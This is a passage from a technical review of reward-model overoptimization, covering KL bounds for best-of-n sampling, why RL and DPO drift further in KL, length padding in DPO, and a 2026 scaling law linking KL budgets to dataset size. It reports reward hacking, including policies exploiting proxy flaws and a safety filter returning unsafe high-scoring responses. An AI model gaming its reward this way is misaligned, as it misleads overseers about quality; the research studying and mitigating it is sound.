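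The formula is accurate for long responses. Beirami and colleagues proved that its error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely response. At *n* = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if δ is under about five in a billion, which is easily true for a paragraph of ordinary prose but not for a one-word answer. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at *n* ≈ 20. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the base policy's probability of the selected response. They conjecture, but have not proved, that on average it never falls below the true KL, and tens of thousands of randomly generated tests support this.

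Gao and colleagues used the formula, so their 10.0 nats at *n* = 60,000 is also an upper bound. Any correction would move the best-of-*n* curve towards lower KL for the same reward and widen its lead over reinforcement learning.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

If proxy scores are normally distributed under the base policy, exponential tilting with a KL divergence of *K* nats raises the mean score by √(2*K*) standard deviations, the largest gain possible at that KL. Best-of-*n* sampling raises the mean, in standard deviations, by the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws.

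| *n* | KL in nats | Gain from best-of-*n*, in standard deviations | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-*n* achieves 92% of the largest gain possible at the same KL when *n* = 10, and about 95% when *n* = 60,000. Tilting could match best-of-1,000's gain of 3.24 standard deviations with a KL of 5.25 nats, about two thirds of a nat less than best-of-1,000 uses.

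The choice of reward measure matters little here. Beirami and colleagues measured the win rate, the probability that the optimized policy's response scores higher than a new sample from the base policy, and found that best-of-*n* achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL. In an example with three possible responses, best-of-*n* and tilting had nearly identical win-rate curves, although they gave the three responses quite different probabilities. Two policies can therefore have the same KL and win rate but still behave differently.

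Randomizing the number of samples removes most of the remaining gap between best-of-n and the tilted policy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many samples and keeps the highest-scoring one. With percentiles as the reward, its KL is never more than 0.007 nats above that of the tilted policy with the same average reward. They describe it as an inference-time approximation to RLHF, since tilting is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. That description applies to RLHF as an optimization problem, but not necessarily to the policies that training produces.

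### Where reinforcement learning spends its KL

Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain, although in theory reinforcement learning should do at least as well per nat. The later fall in gold reward also came at a much higher KL with PPO. The KL of best-of-*n* grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the KL of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

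The policies that Wolf and colleagues trained began to collapse at a KL of around 200 nats from the base policy. By the formula, best-of-*n* would need about 10⁸⁷ samples per prompt to reach that KL. If proxy scores were normally distributed and the policy gained as much score as possible for its KL, 200 nats would raise the average score by 20 standard deviations.

The chain rule for KL makes it possible to separate the useful part from the rest. Let *s* be a response's proxy score, and let a superscript *s* mark a policy's distribution of scores. Then

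$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{s}\,\|\,\pi_0^{s})+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^{s}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. The second measures how much the policy has changed the relative probabilities of responses with the same score, which can't affect the proxy reward. Best-of-*n* and tilting don't change those relative probabilities, so their second term is zero and all of their KL comes from the change in scores. In reinforcement learning the second term can be positive, because a gradient step that favours a high-scoring response also changes the probabilities of many others through the shared weights.

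Suppose a trained policy has the same distribution of scores as best-of-1,000, but always opens its responses with a phrase that the base policy uses one time in a hundred. If the phrase doesn't affect the reward, it adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the policy's KL from the base policy, for a total of 10.5 nats. Best-of-*n* would need 100,000 samples to reach that KL. Using KL to compare the trained policy with best-of-*n* would therefore overstate the amount of search reflected in the trained policy's scores by a factor of 100.

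Gao and colleagues offer a looser version of this explanation. Best-of-*n* searches close to the base policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so steps in independent random directions would make it grow in proportion to the number of steps. Growth with the square of that number suggests a persistent drift in one direction, and some of that drift may have nothing to do with the reward. Whether the drift harms the true reward depends on which behaviors are changing, and a harmless stock phrase adds as much KL as an equally rare habit of inventing references.

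KL can also understate how much a change matters. As in the example of the leaked password, a rare failure can become far more common while adding only a fraction of a nat, and this can matter much more than 4.6 nats from stock phrases. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, even though it gives clean trends and consistent peaks within any one algorithm.

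### The proxy score as a gauge

Both methods exist to raise the proxy score, so that score is an obvious alternative to KL as a measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy score instead of KL. Early on, reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-*n* to achieve the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. Even within reinforcement learning, the proxy score can be misleading, as the runs with a KL penalty showed.

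The proxy score also has no natural unit, since adding a constant to a reward model's output or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks responses. Gao and colleagues therefore recentred and rescaled the scores before comparing reward models. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, take this as a reason to judge a reward model by how often it orders a pair of typical responses differently from the true reward, because best-of-*n* depends only on order.

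Proxy win rate avoids the problem of units, but it saturates. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99.0% at *n* = 100, 99.9% at *n* = 1,000 and 99.998% at *n* = 60,000. KL rises from 3.6 to 10 nats over the same range, so it still distinguishes degrees of selection whose win rates differ by less than one percentage point.

The score term of the chain rule has no arbitrary unit, does not level off at 100%, and ignores any change that leaves the scores alone, but it is hard to estimate. One would rank the trained policy's scores among those of many base-policy samples, and once the trained policy outscores every sample, the ranking can no longer show by how much. An estimate would take tens of thousands of samples per prompt at 10 nats, and at 200 nats no feasible number would be enough. For a heavily trained policy, the total KL is easy to estimate but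 includes changes that don't affect the scores, while the score term is infeasible to estimate.

### Where in n the true reward turns down

Best-of-*n* has so tidy a KL that one might hope to read off a safe number of samples. Khalaf and colleagues worked out when more samples stop helping. Suppose *r*(*u*) is the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile *u*. The average true reward of best-of-*n* then stops rising when

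$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Equivalently, at that *n*, true reward is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the proxy percentile among the responses best-of-*n* selects. Selected responses with higher proxy percentiles tend to have higher true reward below that *n* and lower true reward above it.

In their toy example, the true reward is proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*), where *u* is a response's proxy-score percentile under the base policy. This reward rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. If the best possible response scores 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single draw and peaks at 0.68 when *n* is 12 or 13, at a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats. It falls to 0.27 by *n* = 100 and 0.03 by *n* = 1,000, while the proxy score keeps rising.

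The curve over *n* can have more than one turning point, although the paper states a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. If the true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 80th proxy percentiles and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others, its average is 0.41 for one draw, 0.50 for two, 0.18 for fifteen, and 0.63 for a hundred. The curve does have at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction only once as the proxy percentile rises, as in the toy example. Otherwise, a developer who sees the true reward fall cannot assume that it will keep falling.

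Khalaf and colleagues tested real reward models on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the true reward, and they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. The true reward's rise and fall was more pronounced when they flipped a quarter of the training labels or used less training data. In some runs the true reward fell as soon as *n* exceeded 1. In others it stayed flat or declined at low and moderate *n*, then rose, a pattern they call reward grokking and do not explain.

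At any given *n*, the KL formula gives all these runs the same number of nats, but some were past their peak while others were still climbing. KL therefore does not locate the turning point even within best-of-*n* unless the reward model is held fixed. HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding that point, needs a sample of true-reward scores, which the paper suggests getting from a stronger and more expensive judge.

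They also studied softer selection, which picks among the *n* samples with probabilities that increase with the proxy score instead of always taking the top one. In a test with 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, they inverted the proxy's ranking for only the top 5% of responses. From *n* ≈ 50, softer selection with a tuned temperature beat plain best-of-*n* by about 10%. One would expect plain best-of-*n* to start doing worse around there, since the best of 50 draws has a 92% chance of landing in the top 5%.

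Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As *n* grew, accuracy improved and then declined while the proxy score kept rising. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the result does not depend on a gold reward model. Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-*n* can overoptimize past a critical *n* and designed an alternative that does not. It penalizes chi-squared divergence from the base policy, which weights large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does.

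In their analysis, even well-tuned best-of-*n* falls short of the best achievable result. Sriraman and Block dispute how much this matters in practice. They find that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal when performance is judged by win rate and reward-model error is measured by disagreements over pairs. They agree that too large an *n* leads to reward hacking, and propose a regularized version whose performance does not decay.

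When best-of-*n* uses a pass-or-fail check instead of a graded score, extra samples soon stop helping. Suppose 20% of a model's programs pass a set of unit tests, and three quarters of those are correct. Picking at random among the programs that pass gives a correct one 75% of the time, however many samples the model draws. The KL also levels off, at log 5, or about 1.6 nats. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the general point that adding computation does not help distinguish false passes from true ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, so an error rate measured on one model may underestimate its successor's at the same *n*.

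The errors can also compound when a system combines a filter with a score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard responses a safety model rejects and then return the highest-scoring remaining response. If 1% of the base policy's responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe response 63% of the time at *n* = 100 and 99% of the time at *n* = 500. The KL is at most 3.6 nats at *n* = 100 and 5.2 nats at *n* = 500.

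## Overoptimization in models trained directly on preference data

Best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning both need a reward model to optimize against. Many developers instead train the policy directly on preference comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) examines whether the true reward still rises and then falls as KL divergence from the base policy grows when there is no separate reward model.

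### The reward inside the policy

DPO rearranges the exponential-tilting formula, the optimum under a KL penalty, so that the reward becomes β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO also assumes that a person prefers response *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the constant cancels. For each pair with a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂, the loss is

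$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\Big).$$

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with β log(π/π₀), called the *implicit reward*, as the reward. The 2023 paper proves that this substitution loses no generality, because any reward function that fits this model of human choice corresponds to some policy.

The coefficient β sets how far the policy must move from the base policy to fit the data. To predict a preference with 90% confidence, the rewards of the two responses must differ by 2.2. Their log probability ratios between the policy and the base policy must then differ by 4.4 nats at β = 0.5 and by 44 nats at β = 0.05.

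Gao and colleagues plotted proxy reward and gold reward against KL and found that the curves separated. Under DPO with a fixed β, the proxy curve would be a straight line whatever the model had learned, because the implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the KL from the base policy.

The loss depends on the pairs in the dataset, while KL is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so the loss does not measure KL even though its derivation includes a KL penalty. Any policy is the best KL-penalized policy for its own implicit reward, so the penalty does not exclude any policy. Cutting a rejected response's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion widens the gap between the pair's log ratios by 13.8 nats, but can add as little as about a millionth of a nat to the KL. In practice the KL rises much more than that, because changing the weights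 to fit the pairs also changes the probabilities of other responses.

### Win rates against KL

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two related methods that use the same implicit reward. The three methods differ in how they treat the margin, which is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Identity preference optimization (IPO) penalizes the margin's squared distance from a fixed target, and SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is wide enough. DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the margin becomes.

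The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them on 92,000 comparisons with seven values of β. Each run made one pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. To approximate the true reward, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order to avoid position bias.

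For all three algorithms, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with the weakest penalties peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 180 weight updates, and then declined as KL kept growing. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dialogue dataset. With 256 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip in one run means little. The evidence for overoptimization is that the pattern recurs across algorithms, penalties and model sizes.

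At the same β, the smallest model reached much higher KL and its performance began to decline almost at once. The largest model's performance declined less, and under IPO hardly at all. Gao and colleagues, however, found that policy size barely changed the KL at which gold reward peaked. The findings are compatible because a model trained directly on preference data is both the policy and the reward model, and Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models allow more KL before gold reward declines.

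Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in *d*, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the formula. These results support using *d* rather than KL as the horizontal axis, but they do not favour the formula over the quadratic in *d*. The formula also gives zero at *d* = 0, whereas a fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons before any preference training.

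The win rate follows a similar curve against KL in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π). During DPO, the probability of the preferred responses often falls. *From r to Q* (2024) explains why this is expected when developers have first fine-tuned the base policy on those responses. The preferred responses are then roughly samples from the base policy, so their average implicit reward is about −β KL(π₀‖π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the base. Rafailov and colleagues used this drop to estimate KL(π₀‖π) and found that win rates improved during the first part of the drop.

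The training statistics were much less informative. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs was clearly related to the win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes how an update can rank a pair in the data more accurately while moving probability towards bad responses that aren't in the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training. Measuring KL is therefore useful even though DPO doesn't require it.

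GPT-4 is itself a proxy, so a falling win rate could partly reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the humans who labeled the training data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoided this mismatch by using one 11-billion-parameter preference model both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results. On four datasets, their IPO-trained policies still improved and then deteriorated as KL grew, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

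### Length and the KL budget

DPO-trained models tend to write long answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied two datasets in which people only slightly preferred longer answers. Preferred answers averaged 80 tokens against 76 for rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 38 against 35 in the Reddit summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the models' own answers.

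Rafailov and colleagues ran the same kind of regression at different model sizes and KL budgets. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs with smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, whether from its size or its KL budget, extrapolates more from simple features.

A rough calculation shows that a tight KL limit can still leave a model ample room to pad its answers. The preferred dialogue answers have a mean length of 80 tokens and a standard deviation of 74, which is about what we would expect if a model stopped after each token with probability 1/80. Halving that probability doubles the average length and adds only 0.31 nats to the KL of the whole answer. The Reddit summaries vary less in length, with a standard deviation of 14 tokens, so doubling their length would take about 3.7 nats if their lengths were normally distributed.

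Park and colleagues added a term to the loss that corrects for the difference in length between the two responses in a pair. In one comparison on the dialogue data, the corrected model finished two passes with a higher win rate than the standard model, with less than 40% of the KL and answers almost half as long. The standard model's win rate had peaked within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the base policy's. Its KL and answer length kept rising after that.

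When Rafailov and colleagues applied the correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, win rates still rose and then fell as KL increased, and the correction may have worsened the fall. At small KL budgets, the corrected model did worse than the standard one, although it did better when the researchers adjusted win rates for length.

GPT-4's preference for length complicates these comparisons. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Some of the standard model's early gain may come from padding that GPT-4 rewards, and its answers may start to get worse at a lower KL than the curve suggests. The decline continues after a length correction, which suggests that the models also exploit other flaws.

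### Explanations for the decline

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy can exploit a reward model's errors because training repeatedly scores new responses. DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to its loss, which leaves the probability of responses outside those pairs almost unconstrained.

Suppose a dataset covers one prompt with three possible responses. One labeler prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If the base policy gives each response a probability of one third, the loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, whatever the probability of the third. The base policy therefore minimizes the loss at a KL of zero, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third response, at a KL of about log 3, or 1.1 nats. The data contain no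 reason to prefer that response.

They also trained a small recurrent network to make three successive choices among three actions. It first learned to imitate three example sequences, then trained on a single preference between two of them. Under all three algorithms, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the training data, sometimes concentrating on a few. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy results, as one would expect if many policies minimize the same loss. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but not how much of the decline in language models it explains.

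Tang and colleagues tested whether broader data would help. They compared offline IPO, trained on a fixed dataset, with online IPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and labels them with a learned preference model. At equal KL, online IPO generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was also higher. They then trained offline on all the pairs from an online run, shuffled. This gave the offline algorithm the same coverage but closed little of the gap on three of the four datasets. The unseen responses in Rafailov and colleagues' account may still matter, but a wider range of pairs is not enough, and it also helps to sample the pairs from the current policy.

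Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, give a reason why. Let ρ be the difference between the two log ratios in the loss. Near the base policy, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho+\tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2\rho^2.$$

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the squared term limits it. When the pairs come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of KL. When they come from the base policy, this holds only while the current policy stays close to the base. In a four-action example, the two gradients pointed in similar directions under a large β but could point in opposing directions under a small one. DPO's squared term therefore stops working as a KL penalty when KL becomes large.

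One remedy gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is relatively likely to write. In a test on Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the judge, most other methods at β = 0.01 peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats (*d* ≈ 5.5) and did not decline. The proposed explanation is that the weights shrink as the policy moves away from the data, so training gradually stops. The 30-nat figure comes from one setup, and other models or datasets may need a different limit.

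Barla and colleagues attribute overoptimization to DPO treating its estimated reward as certain, even where the data barely support it. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all of them assign high probability. On four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, this method outperformed ordinary DPO. Some other variants add a stronger penalty, such as chi-squared divergence, for a similar purpose.

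### KL measured after training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert says that direct methods still overoptimize but allow fixed KL distances, which makes the trade-off easier to manage. Rafailov and colleagues' results only partly support this. A smaller β leads to a higher KL, but the final KL also depends on the algorithm, the model size and the length of training. A developer who wants a particular KL has to measure it during training and stop or adjust β.

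*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites TR-DPO, a DPO variant that updates the reference model during training. The TR-DPO paper attributes overoptimization to the loss surface flattening as the margin grows. Because the reference moves, the log ratios in the loss no longer measure distance from the base policy, so anyone tracking total drift must compute it separately.

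KL can also level off while a model continues to fit its preference data more strongly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a length-normalized form of DPO and found that KL rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token as the preference margin grew to about 5. KL then stayed at 0.082 while the margin grew to about 7. The researchers measured KL only on reference answers to one text-extraction task, and they caution that the model may have drifted further on others.

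*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) shows how much the choice of text can affect measured KL. It measures KL per token on fixed contexts, the preceding tokens from which a speech model predicts the next one. Between two stages of training with one method, KL fell from 0.019 to 0.016 on contexts from expert speech but rose from 0.058 to 0.098 on contexts from the initial student model. With another method, KL doubled from 0.165 to 0.331 without a clear change in word error rate, a measure of how intelligible the speech is. Two other methods produced models with higher KL but lower error rates. These figures measure drift on chosen contexts, whereas the scaling laws use KL over whole responses sampled from the optimized policy, so the two can't be plotted on the same axis.

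## How much KL a preference dataset can support: the 2026 scaling law

Reward models and directly trained policies both learn from a finite set of comparisons, so the amount of data should limit how far a policy can usefully move from the base policy. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data in 2022 but found no clean rule for how their coefficients changed with it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one. With *M* comparisons and at most *K* nats of KL, the gain in true reward over the base policy grows roughly as the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller.

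### Choosing from a pool of compared responses

The theory treats language as selection from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is independently admissible (a candidate answer) with probability *p*.

The developer has labels for *M* pairs of responses, and chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The base policy picks an admissible response without information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the labels when it picks, and its average KL from the base policy can be at most *K*. The gain, Δ, is the optimized policy's average true reward minus μ.

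The parameter *p* measures how well data collected on one prompt carries over to others. If *p* is 1, every compared response is a candidate answer to every prompt. If *p* is 0.01, only about one in a hundred of the compared responses is a candidate answer to a given prompt, and the labels on the rest don't help with that prompt.

### The limit set by KL

Exponential tilting gains σ√(2*K*) when rewards are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy in their model can gain more, however it uses its data. Their proof relies on a fact behind the tilting formula, known as the entropy inequality: expected reward minus β times KL is never more than β log *Z*, where *Z* is the average of the exponentiated reward under the base policy. Write *t* for 1/β and *R* for the true reward of the chosen response. Then for any positive *t*,

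$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big].$$

The base policy ignores rewards, so *R* follows the original normal distribution when the base policy chooses. The average of the exponential is then exp(*t*²σ²/2), and the inequality becomes

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every *t*, and the right side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where each term is σ√(*K*/2) and their sum is σ√(2*K*).

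The square-root shape comes from an older problem in statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied analysts who look at their data before deciding which result to report. One of their examples is a researcher who correlates the activity of 2,000 genes with weight loss and reports the gene with the highest correlation. That correlation tends to shrink when someone repeats the study, because it was the highest partly by chance.

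They proved that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2*I*), where σ describes the noise in each estimate and *I* is the mutual information between the noise and the analyst's choice. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of the analyst's choice given a dataset and its distribution across all possible datasets, averaged over datasets. The distribution across all datasets plays the part of the base policy. If the 2,000 estimates are independent and equally noisy with no real effect behind them, always reporting the largest uses log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and the average exaggeration is at most 3.9σ. Reporting a random one of the top 20 uses 4.6 nats and lowers the limit to 3.0σ.

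In this example, everything the researcher gains by selection is error. A policy optimized against a proxy reward gains some true reward and some error, and the same argument limits both. If the proxy's errors have normal tails with standard deviation *s* under the base policy, the gain in proxy reward can exceed the gain in true reward by at most *s*√(2*K*). This bound depends on those tails, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that controlling KL is enough for good outcomes when the errors are independent and light-tailed.

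*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggested, as one of its "bolder guesses", that the line relating reward to the square root of KL might be an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of this for any optimized policy, however it was trained, provided that the tails of the reward under the base policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the bound becomes σ√(2*K*) + *cK*, where *K* is the KL and *c* grows with the heaviness of the tail. At high KL the second term dominates, and reward can rise in proportion to KL instead of its square root.

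### The limit set by data

The bound σ√(2*K*) would apply even to a policy with access to every true reward. To account for the dataset, Aouad and colleagues first consider the responses that nobody compared. Because rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about these responses, and each has an average reward of μ given the information available to the policy. Any gain must therefore come from compared responses that the prompt admits.

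Let *W* be the largest amount by which the reward of any such response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The policy's gain cannot be more than the average of *W*. There are at most 2*M* compared responses, and on average the prompt admits at most 2*pM* of them. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tW}\big]\le 1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

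Because the exponential function is convex, *t* times the average of *W* is at most the logarithm of the left side. Therefore

$$\Delta\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*, so the same choice of *t* gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). Putting the two limits together,

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof uses only the number of responses the annotators saw, so the limit would be the same if they reported each response's exact reward instead of choosing between two.

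### A dataset that comes close to the limit

To show that the limit is not far too loose, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2*M*) responses, which takes at most *M* comparisons and gives the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, that covers 774 responses.

The base policy picks uniformly among the prompt's ranked responses. The optimized policy draws about *e*ᴷ of them at random, or takes all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked. This is nearly best-of-*n*, and its KL is at most the logarithm of the number drawn. If *K* is too small to allow two draws, the policy draws a pair and picks the better response with probability (1 + √*K*)/2, which is 75% at *K* = 0.25.

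When *K* and the number of admissible ranked responses are large, the gain approaches

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

The construction can therefore use only log(*p*√(2*M*)) nats of KL, whereas the upper limit keeps rising until the KL reaches log(1 + 2*pM*). The table compares these two values.

| Comparisons | *p* | KL at which the upper limit stops rising, in nats | KL the construction can use, in nats |
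|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 300,000 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

Aouad and colleagues describe their bounds on the gain as within a factor of √2 of each other. This holds when *p* is near 1, or when *p* is fixed and the dataset is enormous, but with *p* = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the factor is about 2.

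Real annotators also disagree, so the theory models noisy labels with the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses, and divides the reward difference by a noise scale. The upper limit is unchanged, because the labels still depend only on the rewards of the compared responses and independent randomness. In the construction, the policy ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons each wins. As the number of comparisons per response grows, the noise averages out and the loss from this imperfect ranking tends to zero.

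That convergence is very slow in the proof. At 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound on the loss is about 30σ even at the most favourable noise level, while a perfect ranking of 774 responses gains only about 3.2σ. The real loss is surely much smaller, but for noisy datasets of practical size the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Setting a KL budget from the data

Aouad and colleagues derive from the upper limit that the KL budget should grow like log(*pM*). A smaller budget leaves some of the available gain unused, and a larger one adds no gain and risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. In best-of-*n* sampling, the KL is roughly log *n* − 1, so ten times the data supports ten times as many candidates per prompt. The construction guarantees only half of the 2.3-nat increase, about 1.15 nats, because its ranked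 set grows with the square root of *M*.

The reward rises much more slowly than the budget. If only log *M* changes, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by about 11%, since √(12.6/10.3) is about 1.11. Doubling the gain would require quadrupling log *M*, which means going from 30,000 comparisons to about 10¹⁸.

A developer can use the scaling law to adjust a KL budget as the dataset grows, but not to set the budget in the first place, because *p* is a stylized quantity that has no direct measurement in a language model. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit stops rising at 13.3 nats if *p* is 1 and at 8.7 nats if *p* is 0.01. A developer could instead find the best KL by experiment on one dataset and add 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons.

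### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M* with a synthetic setup like that of Gao and colleagues, using a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model to supply the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

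For each proxy they tried many values of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. Then they fitted *a* + *b* *f*(*M*) to these peak rewards for four choices of *f*. The table gives the R² of each fit for several settings.

| Proxy size, labels and method | √log *M* | log *M* | √*M* | *M* |
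|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-*n* | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-*n* | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-*n* | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, √log *M* growth fit the results with an R² between 0.970 and 0.992 across all sizes and both methods. In the noisy runs, where 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. Growth proportional to *M* or √*M* fit clearly worse in every case, which matters when deciding whether to buy more labels.

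The evidence for √log *M* over plain log *M* is much weaker. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log *M* for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest, and with noisy labels log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two functions are hard to distinguish because they are almost linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (R² of about 0.998). Separating them would take a far wider range of dataset sizes.

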